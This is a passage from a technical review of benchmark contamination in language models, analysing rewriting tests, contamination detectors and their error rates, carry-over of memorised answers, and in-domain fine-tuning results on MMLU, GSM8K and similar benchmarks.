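Here α is the share of items that the model has seen, *P*<sub>0</sub> is the distribution of outputs for unseen items, and *P*<sub>1</sub> is the distribution for seen ones. If the two distributions are identical, the detector cannot pick up exposure, however many items it tests. If the evaluator does not know *P*<sub>0</sub> for the model, any set of outputs could in principle come from a clean model. A finding of "no evidence" may therefore mean that the benchmark is clean or that the detector is weak. To tell these apart, Shihab and colleagues require comparable items, some that the model is known to have seen and some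 that it is known not to have seen.

The evaluator therefore needs more information, but it doesn't have to come from a detector. A reliable estimate of the clean score or the carry-over rate would also be enough. ConStat, for instance, estimates inflation by comparing the model with reference models on reference benchmarks.

### Small drops are also hard to measure

On Zhu and colleagues' sample of 850 MMLU items, a drop of one or two points could easily be chance. A score of 88% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points, and a score of 82% has a margin of about 2.6. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin on the 6-point drop would be about 3.4 points. The margin can be smaller because each rewritten item has an original counterpart. It is about 1.6 points if 6% of the items change from right to wrong and none change the other way.

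More items would reduce this error but would not solve the main problem. With unlimited items, the two models in the table would still score exactly 88% and 82%.

The rewritten items may also be slightly harder or easier. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) treats the observed gap as the sum of an advantage from exposure and the gap the same model would show if it had never seen the items. It estimates the second part using problems that were never public. This makes false accusations rare but small effects hard to detect. In simulations with 800 GSM8K problems and 200 private ones, its rule for claiming contamination detected a 5-point advantage in 6% of audits and a 10-point advantage in 58%. A simpler test, which checked only whether the gap was larger than chance, detected the 5-point advantage almost every time but could not attribute it to exposure.

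### Leaking the same items one, three and five times

Chai and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment tests the argument directly, because their clean counterparts provide the clean scores. They tested each model on the leaked items, on paraphrases of them that were not in the training data, and on unleaked items from the same benchmark.

The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU in per cent. The last two columns are in percentage points.

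| Copies of each item in training | Leaked items | Paraphrases | Drop | Inflation on leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean model) | 45.1 | 43.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 1.6 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 1.7 | 44.1 |
| 5 | 99.5 | 97.2 | 2.3 | 54.4 |

The drop hardly changes while the inflation rises from 0 to 54 points. The clean model also does 1.7 points worse on the paraphrases, so the contaminated models show almost no extra drop. In the simple model, the carry-over rate is close to 1 at every dose. This strongly supports the claim that severe contamination can produce a small drop.

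However, the row for a single copy is a problem for the second step of the argument. One copy is the mildest contamination in the experiment, and the drop is small, but the model's score is already 16.6 points too high, so the drop isn't small because the model memorised little. The claim that mild contamination gives a small drop because little was memorised holds if "mild" means low inflation, but it can fail if "mild" means few repetitions.

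The other two models lost somewhat more on the paraphrases as the number of copies increased. For Qwen2.5, the drop went from −0.1 points in the clean model to 0.6, 3.3 and 3.9 points with one, three and five copies. For Llama 3, it went from 1.1 to 0.6, 2.0 and 3.1 points. With five copies, the inflation was 31 points for Qwen2.5 and 42 for Llama 3, so a drop of 3 or 4 points would still have greatly understated the inflation. Chai and colleagues do not state how many items their test sets contained, so it is hard to judge whether these small increases are more than chance.

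### What the ITD results add

In Chai and colleagues' tests, ITD had little effect on Mistral with one or five copies, as with three. Accuracy on the leaked MMLU items fell by only 0.7 points with one copy and 0.1 with five. These figures seem to confirm the pattern in the table, but the procedure behind them is unclear. Chai and colleagues say only that an auxiliary language model rewrites the prompts. They do not name a detector, a threshold, the rewriting model or the number of rewrites. They also classify ITD as a method that needs no access to the model's internals, although the detector in Zhu and colleagues' version needs token probabilities.

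The TruthfulQA results are a reason for caution, because Mistral's reported accuracy is identical with and without ITD, to a tenth of a percentage point, on all three test sets and at all three doses. Chai and colleagues' own paraphrases did change some of Mistral's scores, so it would be surprising if ITD had reworded every question and left all nine scores unchanged. The detector may have flagged few or no items. If so, the unchanged scores reveal little about the effect of rewriting, and the scores on the separate paraphrases are better evidence.

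Llama 3 behaved differently. ITD lowered its accuracy on leaked MMLU items by 1.3 points with one copy but by 16.8 points with five, from 99.2% to 82.4%. The larger drop would have alerted an evaluator, although the score was still about 25 points above the clean score. Greater difficulty in the rewritten items may explain a little of this drop, since ITD also lowered the same model's accuracy by 3.1 points on MMLU items that had not leaked. But most of it probably reflects disrupted memorisation. The same model lost only 3.1 points on Chai and colleagues' own paraphrases, so whether severe contamination shows up can depend on who rewrites the items and how.

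### Gains on items that never leaked

None of the items in the third test set were in the training data. Scores on them still rose, but by very different amounts on the two benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the training data contained three copies of each leaked item.

| Model | TruthfulQA, clean | TruthfulQA, contaminated | MMLU, clean | MMLU, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
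| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 86.1 | 40.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.2 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3 | 45.2 | 92.8 | 54.9 | 66.9 |

On TruthfulQA, Mistral gained 59 points on items it had never seen, compared with 69 on the leaked ones, so most of the gain did not depend on remembering particular answers. TruthfulQA covers many unrelated misconceptions, so the leaked items probably did not teach the model the facts it needed for the others. The model may have learned a pattern in the benchmark, such as the style or position of correct options. Chai and colleagues do not report checking for this.

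On MMLU, Mistral gained 44 points on the leaked items but only 7 on the others, so most of the gain was specific to the leaked items, yet it still carried over to their paraphrases. The small drops on the two benchmarks therefore seem to have different causes. The model appears to have mainly learned something about the whole test on TruthfulQA, while on MMLU it mainly learned answers it could still give when the questions were reworded.

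More repetition did not much increase the gain on unleaked items. A single copy raised Mistral's score on unleaked TruthfulQA items by 60 points. On MMLU, the gain shrank from 8.6 points with one copy to 5.7 with five.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a similar spillover on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Fine-tuning on items with the same meaning as some test items raised all three models' accuracy on the remaining test items. After ten epochs, one model led its cleanly fine-tuned counterpart by 15.3 points on the items with duplicates in training and by 11.4 points on the rest. For another model, the lead on the rest appeared only late in training, and part of it came from the clean model getting worse.

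The simple model above assumes that inflation comes from memorised items, so it does not cover this kind of gain. Zhu and colleagues' solution has trouble with it too. Suppose a developer trained Mistral on half of TruthfulQA and an evaluator tested it on the other half. The score would be about 59 points too high, yet a perfect detector of leaked items would correctly flag nothing, and rewriting the items might change the score little.

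### When severe contamination does produce a large drop

Zhu and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the third step of their argument does not always hold. Their contaminated Llama 2 model lost 26.2 points on the MMLU sample when they rewrote every item. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on MATH are a stronger counterexample, because their advantage disappeared on altered problems at every dose. Severe contamination produces a small drop only when the carry-over rate is high.

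Opoku and Banahene also describe counter-evidence from a 2026 study by Xiao and Cheng, who reanalysed results from 74 Llama 2 models with known kinds of contamination. Xiao and Cheng subtracted a clean base model's drop from each contaminated model's drop. This was essential because clean models lost about 21 points from paraphrasing alone on one benchmark. The remaining drop grew with the dose and reached 18.7 points for models trained on the test set, but was close to zero for models trained only on the official training items. When the leaked data contained the paraphrases instead of the originals, the drop became negative (−9.1 points) because those models did better on the paraphrases.

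Opoku and Banahene's own experiment had a more mixed result. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples that included 100 GSM8K problems, and compared results on those problems with results on 100 problems they had left out. They repeated the training four times per model with different random seeds. On average, the leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Only the 6-point difference would appear as a rewriting drop. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the gain was larger on the paraphrases (21 points) than on the leaked wording (18 points), so contamination made the drop smaller than it would have been without the leak.

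With the same model, Opoku and Banahene also tested two kinds of rewriting on ARC, a multiple-choice science benchmark. After training on 100 leaked items, the model scored 100% on the original items, 98% when only the question was reworded, and 60% when the options were reworded too. Before training, it scored 46%, 42% and 38%. Rewriting only the question would therefore have hidden the leak almost completely, while rewriting the options too would have exposed it. A language model wrote and screened the paraphrases that also changed the options, and no person checked them. But if these paraphrases were harder in general, scores on the control items would have fallen too, and they barely changed.

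The next table compares carry-over across experiments. Carry-over is the gain on rewritten items divided by the gain on the original wording, with both gains in percentage points. For Llama 2, the clean score is the model's score before training, and the figures come from the runs in which Zhu and colleagues rewrote every seen item.

| Experiment | Benchmark | Gain, original wording | Gain, rewritten items | Implied carry-over |
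|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues, Mistral-7B, three copies | MMLU | 44.1 | 44.1 | 1.00 |
| Chai and colleagues, Llama 3, three copies | MMLU | 34.5 | 33.6 | 0.97 |
| Chai and colleagues, Qwen2.5, three copies | MMLU | 23.5 | 20.1 | 0.86 |
| Opoku and Banahene, four small models | GSM8K | 25.2 | 19.2 | 0.76 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 27.5 | 16.2 | 0.59 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 41.8 | 15.6 | 0.37 |

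These ratios include every gain that survives rewriting, even gains from useful skills the model learned, so they are probably somewhat higher than the true carry-over of memorised answers. The experiments also differ in their models, doses and rewriting methods, so the table does not show which of these factors matters most.

High carry-over appears to be common in Sun and colleagues' data. On average across ten models, mild contamination changed whether a model answered correctly on 11.8% of the original MMLU items and 10.1% of the items rewritten in the style of ITD. Intensive contamination did so on 14.8% of the original items and 12.3% of the rewritten ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 25.2% and 23.2% for mild contamination, and 26.3% and 22.9% for intensive. Some of these changes are losses or noise, so the figures do not give an exact carry-over rate. But if most of the changes are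 gains from the leak, most of the gain remained after rewriting under both mild and intensive contamination.

Telling mild from severe memorisation is therefore not impossible in every case, but "impossible" is a fair description when an evaluator has only a small drop to go on. If the new items are no harder, a large drop shows that the score was inflated by at least that amount, but a small drop sets no useful upper limit on the inflation. With a carry-over rate of 0.37, a 6-point drop would mean about 10 points of inflation, and with a rate of 0.76 it would mean 25. Even for their own models, where they knew exactly which items had leaked, Opoku and Banahene could only place the share of inflation that survives rewriting between 50% and 113%. At 50%, a 6-point drop would mean 12 points of inflation, and at 113% the drop could not be used to estimate the inflation.

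## How in-domain fine-tuning makes rewritten questions familiar

Rewriting a question changes its wording and, on GSM8K, its story. Anything a model has learned that does not depend on the wording or story still helps it answer the rewritten question. In-domain fine-tuning can teach at least four such things: the format of the answers, the templates behind the problems, paraphrases of the test items, and a link between a question's meaning and its answer.

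### Answer formats and problem templates

The MMLU rewrites of Zhu and colleagues keep the four lettered options, so a model that has practised choosing among lettered options keeps that advantage. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* gives an idea of its size. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 base models, which had not been fine-tuned for chat or instructions. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Around that time, some developers had started mixing instructions and question-answering material into their pretraining data.

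To find out what the newer models had learned, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied the test format. On ARC and on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, evaluators normally calculate how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options, and count the most probable one as its answer. Tested this way, the newer models had no significant advantage. Adding lettered options to the same questions produced a gap about as large as the one on MMLU, and removing them from MMLU questions eliminated the MMLU gap. The newer models were therefore mostly better at multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more. Fine-tuning the older models on other multiple-choice tests and maths problems reproduced the gaps, which supports this explanation.

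Answering multiple-choice questions is a real skill, but MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge. The equivalent skill on GSM8K is working in steps and putting the final answer where the grading program reads it. Rewriting the questions doesn't affect either skill.

Templates are closer to what a benchmark tests. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out a GSM8K training problem and test problem that differ in little more than names and numbers, although the benchmark's writers tried to avoid such pairs. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his dad's age and twice his brother's. The model has to add the current ages of the dad and the brother (50). In the training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. The model has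 to add Alex's and Allison's current ages (47).

A rewrite of the Emil problem in Zhu and colleagues' style would keep its numbers. The rewrite would differ less from the Emil problem than the Emil problem does from the Diane problem, so a model that has learned the method from the Diane problem can solve both versions of the Emil problem without remembering the original.

Whether this is real skill depends on how widely the method applies. A model that can solve every problem of this form has learned something, but it might fail if asked how old Emil was when his brother was born (12). Yang and colleagues suspect that models trained on such pairs mostly memorise solutions, but they did not test this. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats the difference between reasoning and memorisation as a matter of degree. After three GSM8K-style problems, solving a fourth may still take reasoning, whereas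 after 10,000 the next one may need only something like "muscle memory". This thought experiment does not identify where the change happens.

### The test items in other words

Yang and colleagues also showed how much a model can gain from training on paraphrases of the test itself. They had a language model reword every benchmark item so that a search for shared word sequences would miss it, then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the reworded items. On the original items, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% for GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% for MMLU. In the accompanying blog post, *Catch me if you can!* (2023), they announced that a small model had reached GPT-4's level and that OpenAI's decontamination method had found no evidence of contamination.

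A rewriting test works in the opposite direction, from originals to new wordings, but a model that carries answers over so easily from paraphrases to originals would probably also cope with an evaluator's new wording. However, the experiment was extreme, with 16 epochs of training on MMLU. Every test item also had a paraphrase in the training data, which left no held-out items for measuring how much of the gain was general.

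Paraphrases can also get into training data by accident, especially when a language model writes the data. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples from an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. Yang and colleagues also found rewordings of 15% of the MATH test problems in MathInstruct, a collection of maths training data.

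*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes a larger search of the training data of the open model Olmo 3, covering all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data. The search looked for "semantic duplicates", training items from which a model could learn everything it needs to solve a test item. It found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a benchmark from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best standard decontamination method removed only 6.5% of the duplicates on CodeForces and far fewer on MBPP.

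The MBPP figure is less alarming than it looks, because many MBPP exercises are routine. One is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several of those. The CodeForces figure is harder to explain this way, although easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have a duplicate.

Not all developers' checks could find such material. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that at most 0.057% of the documents in its synthetic datasets shared a ten-word sequence with a benchmark item, and calls this negligible. But the paraphrases of Yang and colleagues pass a ten-word check, so this result is not evidence that the data is free of such paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 evaluation items in meaning as well as wording,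 which is better suited to finding paraphrases.

### Memory for meaning

A model that has seen only the original wording of an item can also recognise a reworded version, as it may have stored the wording in pieces. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models can memorise a text from several slightly different copies of it. The experiment measured how often a detector ranks a seen text above an unseen one, which would be half the time by chance. The figure was 90% with ten exact copies in training and 87% with ten copies that each had four tokens replaced. When about a third of the tokens differed, it was 68%, compared with 59% for a single exact copy. Synonym rewrites of MMLU questions leave many words in place, so a model could recognise them by their wording alone.

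Other results suggest that models can memorise a question's meaning. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and options, and it scored 80.9% on the English original. Chinese and English share very few tokens besides numbers and formulas, so the model must have linked most answers to something other than the words.

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for traces of this inside models. It measured which digit was most likely to start the answer at each layer of the network, and found that this preference forms in earlier layers for problems the model has apparently memorised. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a classifier trained on this pattern flagged 95.6% of the memorised problems in their original wording and 63.1% after rephrasing, but only 2.2% of the rephrased clean problems. After translation into French, it flagged only 20% of the memorised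 problems. Rephrasing reduced the detection rate of another test, which checked whether the model could complete the problem text word for word, from 100% to 16.7%.

The classifier may have achieved these results partly by learning to tell the benchmarks apart, since the memorised problems came from older competitions and benchmarks and the clean ones from newer ones. He and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on particular problems, which raised the share that a fixed classifier flagged from 2% to as much as 45%. This shows that training can produce the trace, but not that the trace survives rewriting.

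A model can remember that the answer to a rewritten GSM8K problem is 3 without doing any arithmetic, so recognising a problem by its meaning is not the skill GSM8K is meant to test. The distinction between memory and skill is less clear on MMLU. One MMLU question asks which meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich, and Yang and colleagues found a passage in a common fine-tuning dataset that gives the answer, corned beef. A model that learned this from the passage and can answer the question in any wording does know the fact. Its score is still misleading if it knows the facts on the test much better than the rest of the subject.

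### Training on half of GSM8K, as originals or as paraphrases

In *DICE*, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that helps separate general familiarity from memory of particular items. They divided the GSM8K test into two halves of 657 problems, used one half as source items for training, which GPT-4 also paraphrased, and left the other half unused. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 on 25,000 samples each. These combined one or five copies of the source items, either as originals or as paraphrases, with general instruction data. A control model got only the general data.

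Tu and colleagues label the two doses 2% and 10%, although 657 items are 2.6% of 25,000 and five copies of each are 13.1%. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original wording of both halves and average accuracy on five other maths benchmarks.

| Added to the general data | LLaMA2, source items | LLaMA2, unused items | LLaMA2, other maths | Phi-2, source items | Phi-2, unused items | Phi-2, other maths |
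|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 4.4 | 5.6 | 27.2 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 21.0 |
| Originals, 2% | 26.9 | 18.1 | 32.6 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 27.7 |
| Originals, 10% | 94.1 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 95.4 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| Paraphrases, 2% | 16.4 | 14.3 | 28.0 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 26.7 |
| Paraphrases, 10% | 29.7 | 30.4 | 24.7 | 27.4 | 31.5 | 19.8 |

With 10% paraphrases, LLaMA2 scores about 25 points higher than the control on both halves. It does no better on the source items, whose paraphrases it has seen five times, than on items it has never seen in any form. Tu and colleagues did not test rewritten versions of the problems, but the score would probably drop very little on them, since the advantage does not depend on recognising particular problems.

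This matches the case that worries Zhu and colleagues, except that there is no sign the model memorised individual items. An evaluator who concluded from the small drop that the model had memorised few answers would probably be right, but the model's score would still be far above the control's.

With 10% originals, the pattern is reversed. LLaMA2 scores 94.1% on the source items and 15.7% on the unused ones, so about 78 points of its advantage are specific to items it has seen. If the rewritten versions were as unfamiliar as the unused items, the score would fall sharply. Even if 59% of the gain carried over, as in Zhu and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the drop would be about 37 points, too large to be mistaken for mild contamination.

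Training on a single copy of the originals is harder to diagnose. LLaMA2's score on the source items rises 22.5 points over the control, but it is only 8.8 points higher than its score on the unused items. A rewriting test would probably detect no more than those 8.8 points, well under half of the gain.

Oddly, five copies of the paraphrases helped much more on unused items than five copies of the originals did. GPT-4's versions may have been easier to learn from if it reworded the worked solutions along with the questions. It is also unclear why paraphrases gave no extra advantage on their source items here, when they raised Llama 2's score above 85% in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues trained their model much more heavily.

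The control scores are also suspiciously low. Zhu and colleagues measured 12.6% on GSM8K for the same Llama 2 model before any fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, which tends to lower scores, and the control may also not have given its answers in the expected form. Part of the 25-point gain could therefore come from the fine-tuned model using the expected format, in which case its mathematical skill improved less than the scores suggest.

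Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley found a similar pattern with an older and weaker model, GPT-2 Large, in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024). They continued pretraining one copy on the test items of a summarisation benchmark and another on an equal number of other items from the same benchmark, then fine-tuned both on a third set. The two copies mostly performed about equally well, so pretraining on the test items helped these models little more than pretraining on similar ones.

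The material apparently has to be quite similar, though. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the training texts closest to MBPP problems, excluding duplicates, raised its score only from 46.4% to 48.8%, which is within the margin of error. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, even fine-tuning on semantic duplicates made little difference or lowered the score.

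### Preparation or contamination

Researchers describe the gains from in-domain training in opposite terms. Zhu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on half of GSM8K, and when it improved on the other half, they wrote that in-domain training helps a model to generalise. Tu and colleagues call training on similar material "in-distribution contamination", and Chai and colleagues also count it as contamination.

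Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make the best case for calling training on the test task preparation, arguing that it "is not a malpractice". A model fresh from pretraining continues text, while its users want answers to questions, and much of developers' work aims to close that gap. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal practice.

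Developers have also traditionally trained on the training sets that come with benchmarks. Palavalli and colleagues therefore reserve the word "contamination" for data that reveals something about the correct answer to at least one test item. A more radical version of the argument is that developers could train on all common tasks. A model that does well only on familiar tasks may be good enough if those are mostly what people ask for.

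Heavy training on GSM8K-like material can make a GSM8K score a poorer guide to performance on other problems, even if no test items leaked. *Skill-Mix* (2023) calls doing this deliberately "cramming for the leaderboard", and points out that a strong model can easily generate the necessary material from a few examples. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) goes further and classes synthetic data as contaminated if it merely follows similar reasoning patterns. This definition seems too broad, because it would cover almost any good maths textbook.

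An earlier form of the objection concerned claims that a model could do a task with no examples ("zero-shot") or only a few. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) used the title term for the presence of a task's training examples, rather than its test items, in the pretraining data. They tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. The models were more likely to beat a baseline of always giving the most common label when a dataset was published before their training data was collected. They rarely beat it by a significant margin on tasks where contamination was impossible.

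Li and Flanigan found no relation between a dataset's age and how well conventionally fine-tuned models did on it, which suggests that newer datasets aren't simply harder. Their direct evidence is more mixed. Vicuna's fine-tuning data contained 33 examples of one language inference task, and it beat its parent model LLaMA by 10.6 points on that task, but it also gained 10.3 points on StrategyQA, for which they found no examples. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old, but its distinction between zero-shot ability and learned skill still matters, since task examples in pretraining make a zero-shot claim false even if they give the model a real skill.

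Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that unequal preparation distorts comparisons between models, and propose fine-tuning every model on the task before testing. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the gain is an ability that extends beyond the benchmark, and less about rankings.

### Transfer to other benchmarks as a test

Tu and colleagues conclude from their experiment that in-domain training does not raise scores on other tests of the same skill. Those scores should rise if the training teaches a general skill. At the 10% dose, both models' averages on the other maths benchmarks fell slightly, whether they were trained on originals or paraphrases. LLaMA2 trained on paraphrases gained 25 points on unused GSM8K items, while its average on the other benchmarks fell from 27.2% to 24.7%.

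But at the 2% dose all four averages rose. Phi-2 with paraphrases gained 9.6 points on unused GSM8K items and 5.7 on the other benchmarks, so more than half of the gain transferred. The models may have learned something general from a small amount of in-domain material, then become too specialised through repetition. These explanations are tentative because Tu and colleagues report no error bars, and differences of one or two points could easily be chance.

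*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports similarly mixed results. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR raised its accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, from 66%, while its score on the TrueDetective puzzles stayed at about 28%. The gain appears confined to MuSR, but random guessing would score about 24% on TrueDetective, and a test this hard for the model may not show a modest improvement in reasoning. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP items did improve performance on another benchmark, raising accuracy by 7 points on unused MBPP items and by almost 12 on HumanEval.

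*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) provides a more favourable case for preparation. Reinforcement learning on synthetic physics problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems adapted from public sources, and by 5.7 points on TPBench, a private benchmark. The model that wrote the synthetic problems might have memorised the public sources and passed their content on, but this would not explain the similar gain on TPBench, so leaked content is unlikely to be the main cause. A better answer format could have helped on all three sets.

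The choice of comparison benchmark can largely decide the outcome. LLaMA2 gained 10.5 points on MAWPS after training on one copy of the GSM8K originals, but MAWPS also consists of short maths word problems, so the gain could come from shared templates. The same model lost a point on MATH, whose competition problems might be too hard for it even if its grade-school arithmetic had really improved. A good comparison benchmark would test the same skill with a different format and templates, and would be easy enough for the model to score well above chance. TrueDetective fails the last condition, and MAWPS and HumanEval are probably too similar to the benchmarks whose items were in the training data.

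## How often the first check is wrong

ITD's detector selects which items to rewrite, and the share of items it flags also serves as a measure of how contaminated a model is. Both uses depend on the detector's miss rate, which is the share of seen items it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of unseen items it flags. To measure these rates, an evaluator needs some items that the model has certainly seen and some that it certainly has not.

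### Error rates in the Llama 2 experiment

Zhu and colleagues had such items because they trained Llama 2 on one half of each benchmark and held out the other.

| | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Seen items flagged | 62.7% | 79.4% |
| Seen items missed | 37.3% | 20.6% |
| Unseen items flagged | 1.2% | 29.8% |

On GSM8K, the detector missed more than a third of the leaked problems but almost never flagged the others. On MMLU it caught more of the leaked questions, but it also flagged three in ten of the questions that Zhu and colleagues had held out.

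They interpret the 29.8% as a sign that Llama 2's pretraining data already included part of MMLU. This is plausible, because many of the questions were on the web before MMLU existed. If all of these flags were correct, and the detector caught earlier exposure as reliably as exposure during the experiment, about 38% of the "unseen" questions (29.8/79.4) had leaked before the experiment began.

The flags could also be false alarms. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold using GPT-4's rewrites, some of which are awkward ("Lowering of temperatures"). A question in standard exam phrasing may be easier to predict than an awkward rewrite, even for a model that has never seen the question. Training on thousands of other MMLU questions could have raised the scores further. The paper's text gives the 29.8% for Llama 2 before this training, but the results table appears to give it for the trained model.

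The experiment cannot show which reading is right. Testing new MMLU-style questions written after Llama 2's release would have helped, because any flag on them would be a false alarm.

If the 29.8% is a false-alarm rate, most of the detector's flags are wrong when few questions have leaked. If 85 of the 850 questions in the MMLU sample had leaked, the detector would flag about 67 of them and 228 of the other 765, so only 23% of its flags would be correct. If half of the sample had leaked, 73% of its flags would be correct.

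### From a flagged rate to the share of items seen

With known error rates, an evaluator can correct the flagged rate. If α is the share of items that the model has seen, the flags come from two groups:

flagged rate = α(1 − miss rate) + (1 − α) × false-alarm rate

Solving for α gives

α = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

This is the mixture that Shihab and colleagues describe, with the detector's output reduced to yes or no. The formula's denominator is the difference between the shares of seen and unseen items that the detector flags, which is 0.615 for GSM8K and 0.496 for MMLU. If the detector does no better than chance, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

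Zhu and colleagues also ran their detector on Phi-3 and Mistral, whose training data they did not know. The table shows the share of items flagged for each model, corrected using the detector's error rates on Llama 2.

| Model and benchmark | Flagged rate | Estimated share seen |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, MMLU sample | 53.2% | 47% |
| Phi-3, GSM8K | 52.8% | 84% |
| Mistral, MMLU sample | 53.4% | 48% |
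| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.1% | −2% |

Phi-3's flagged rates on the two benchmarks are almost the same, but the estimated shares of items it has seen are very different. On MMLU, many of the flags could be false alarms. On GSM8K, false alarms are rare and the detector misses many seen items, so the true share is probably much higher than the flagged rate of 52.8%.

These estimates are only illustrative because they use error rates measured on a different model, Llama 2. The estimated share for Mistral is negative because the detector flagged only about one of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, it should have flagged about 16 even if Mistral had seen none of them. Its false-alarm rate on Mistral must therefore be lower than on Llama 2.

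Phi-3's error rates may differ from Llama 2's because each model has its own threshold, and because Phi-3 is instruction-tuned while the Llama 2 in the experiment started as a base model. Llama 2 had also only just seen the leaked items, so if Phi-3 saw GSM8K early in pretraining, its miss rate would probably be higher than 37.3%. But a miss rate of 50% would put the estimated share at 106%, which is impossible, so either Phi-3's miss rate is below 50% or its false-alarm rate is well above 1.2%. If the false-alarm rate were 30% and the miss rate stayed at 37.3%, the GSM8K estimate would fall from 84% to 70%.

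For MMLU, the estimate also depends on whether the 29.8% flag rate reflects false alarms. If those flags correctly detected earlier contamination, the false-alarm rate would be close to zero, and the estimated share of items Phi-3 had seen would be 67% instead of 47%. Even a correct estimate would not show how many answers the model had memorised.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Shihab and colleagues give a lower bound for α that holds at a chosen confidence level and works with any detector that scores items between 0 and 1. It needs independent samples of benchmark items, items known to be clean and items known to be seen. With 850 items in each sample and 95% confidence, Phi-3's 47% would become "at least 21%", even if the error rates were Phi-3's own. If less than about a fifth of the benchmark had leaked, the bound would usually be zero. In their own tests, Shihab and colleagues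 also found that the bound was valid but too weak to be informative at realistic sample sizes.

### What the errors do to a corrected score

An evaluator could also discard the flagged items and report the score on the rest. Chai and colleagues derive what this score will be. Two groups of items remain: unleaked items that the detector correctly left alone, and leaked items that it missed. As shares of the original benchmark, these are

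unleaked items kept = (1 − α)(1 − false-alarm rate)

leaked items kept = α × miss rate

The filtered score is the average accuracy on the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

filtered score = (unleaked items kept × accuracy on unleaked items + leaked items kept × accuracy on leaked items) / (unleaked items kept + leaked items kept)

Chai and colleagues' simulations use an accuracy of 50% on unleaked items and 90% on leaked ones. In their tests, Min-K% Prob missed about 14% of leaked items when they set its false-alarm rate to 10%. If half of the benchmark leaked, removing the flagged items leaves 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the original items as unleaked and 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 as leaked, and the filtered score is (0.45 × 50% + 0.07 × 90%)/0.52 = 55.4%.

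The table gives the same calculation for other shares. The last column is for the case where the evaluator rewrites the flagged items instead of discarding them and the rewriting works perfectly, so only the missed items keep their inflated accuracy.

| Share of items leaked | Score without filtering | Score after discarding flagged items | Items left out of 1,000 | Score after perfect rewriting |
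|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 824 | 50.6% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 55.4% | 520 | 52.8% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 73.3% | 216 | 55.0% |

The same detector removes most of the inflation when 10% of the items leaked, but only about a third of it when 90% did. In the last row, 126 of the 216 remaining items are leaked ones the detector missed. Misses therefore matter most when a large share of the benchmark has leaked, and false alarms when a small share has.

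In the last column, rewriting does better than discarding. Rewritten items stay in the test, so the missed items remain a small part of it. The advantage shrinks if the model still gives its memorised answers to the reworded items, as it often did in the experiments on MMLU.

The formula assumes that the leaked items the detector misses are typical of all leaked items. Zhu and colleagues' GSM8K results suggest that this assumption can be too pessimistic, because their detector seems to have missed mainly problems that the model was not answering from memory. If we pool their seen and unseen halves into one benchmark, the formula predicts a filtered score of 24.5%, but the actual filtered score would have been about 19.3%, less than a point above the score on unseen problems.

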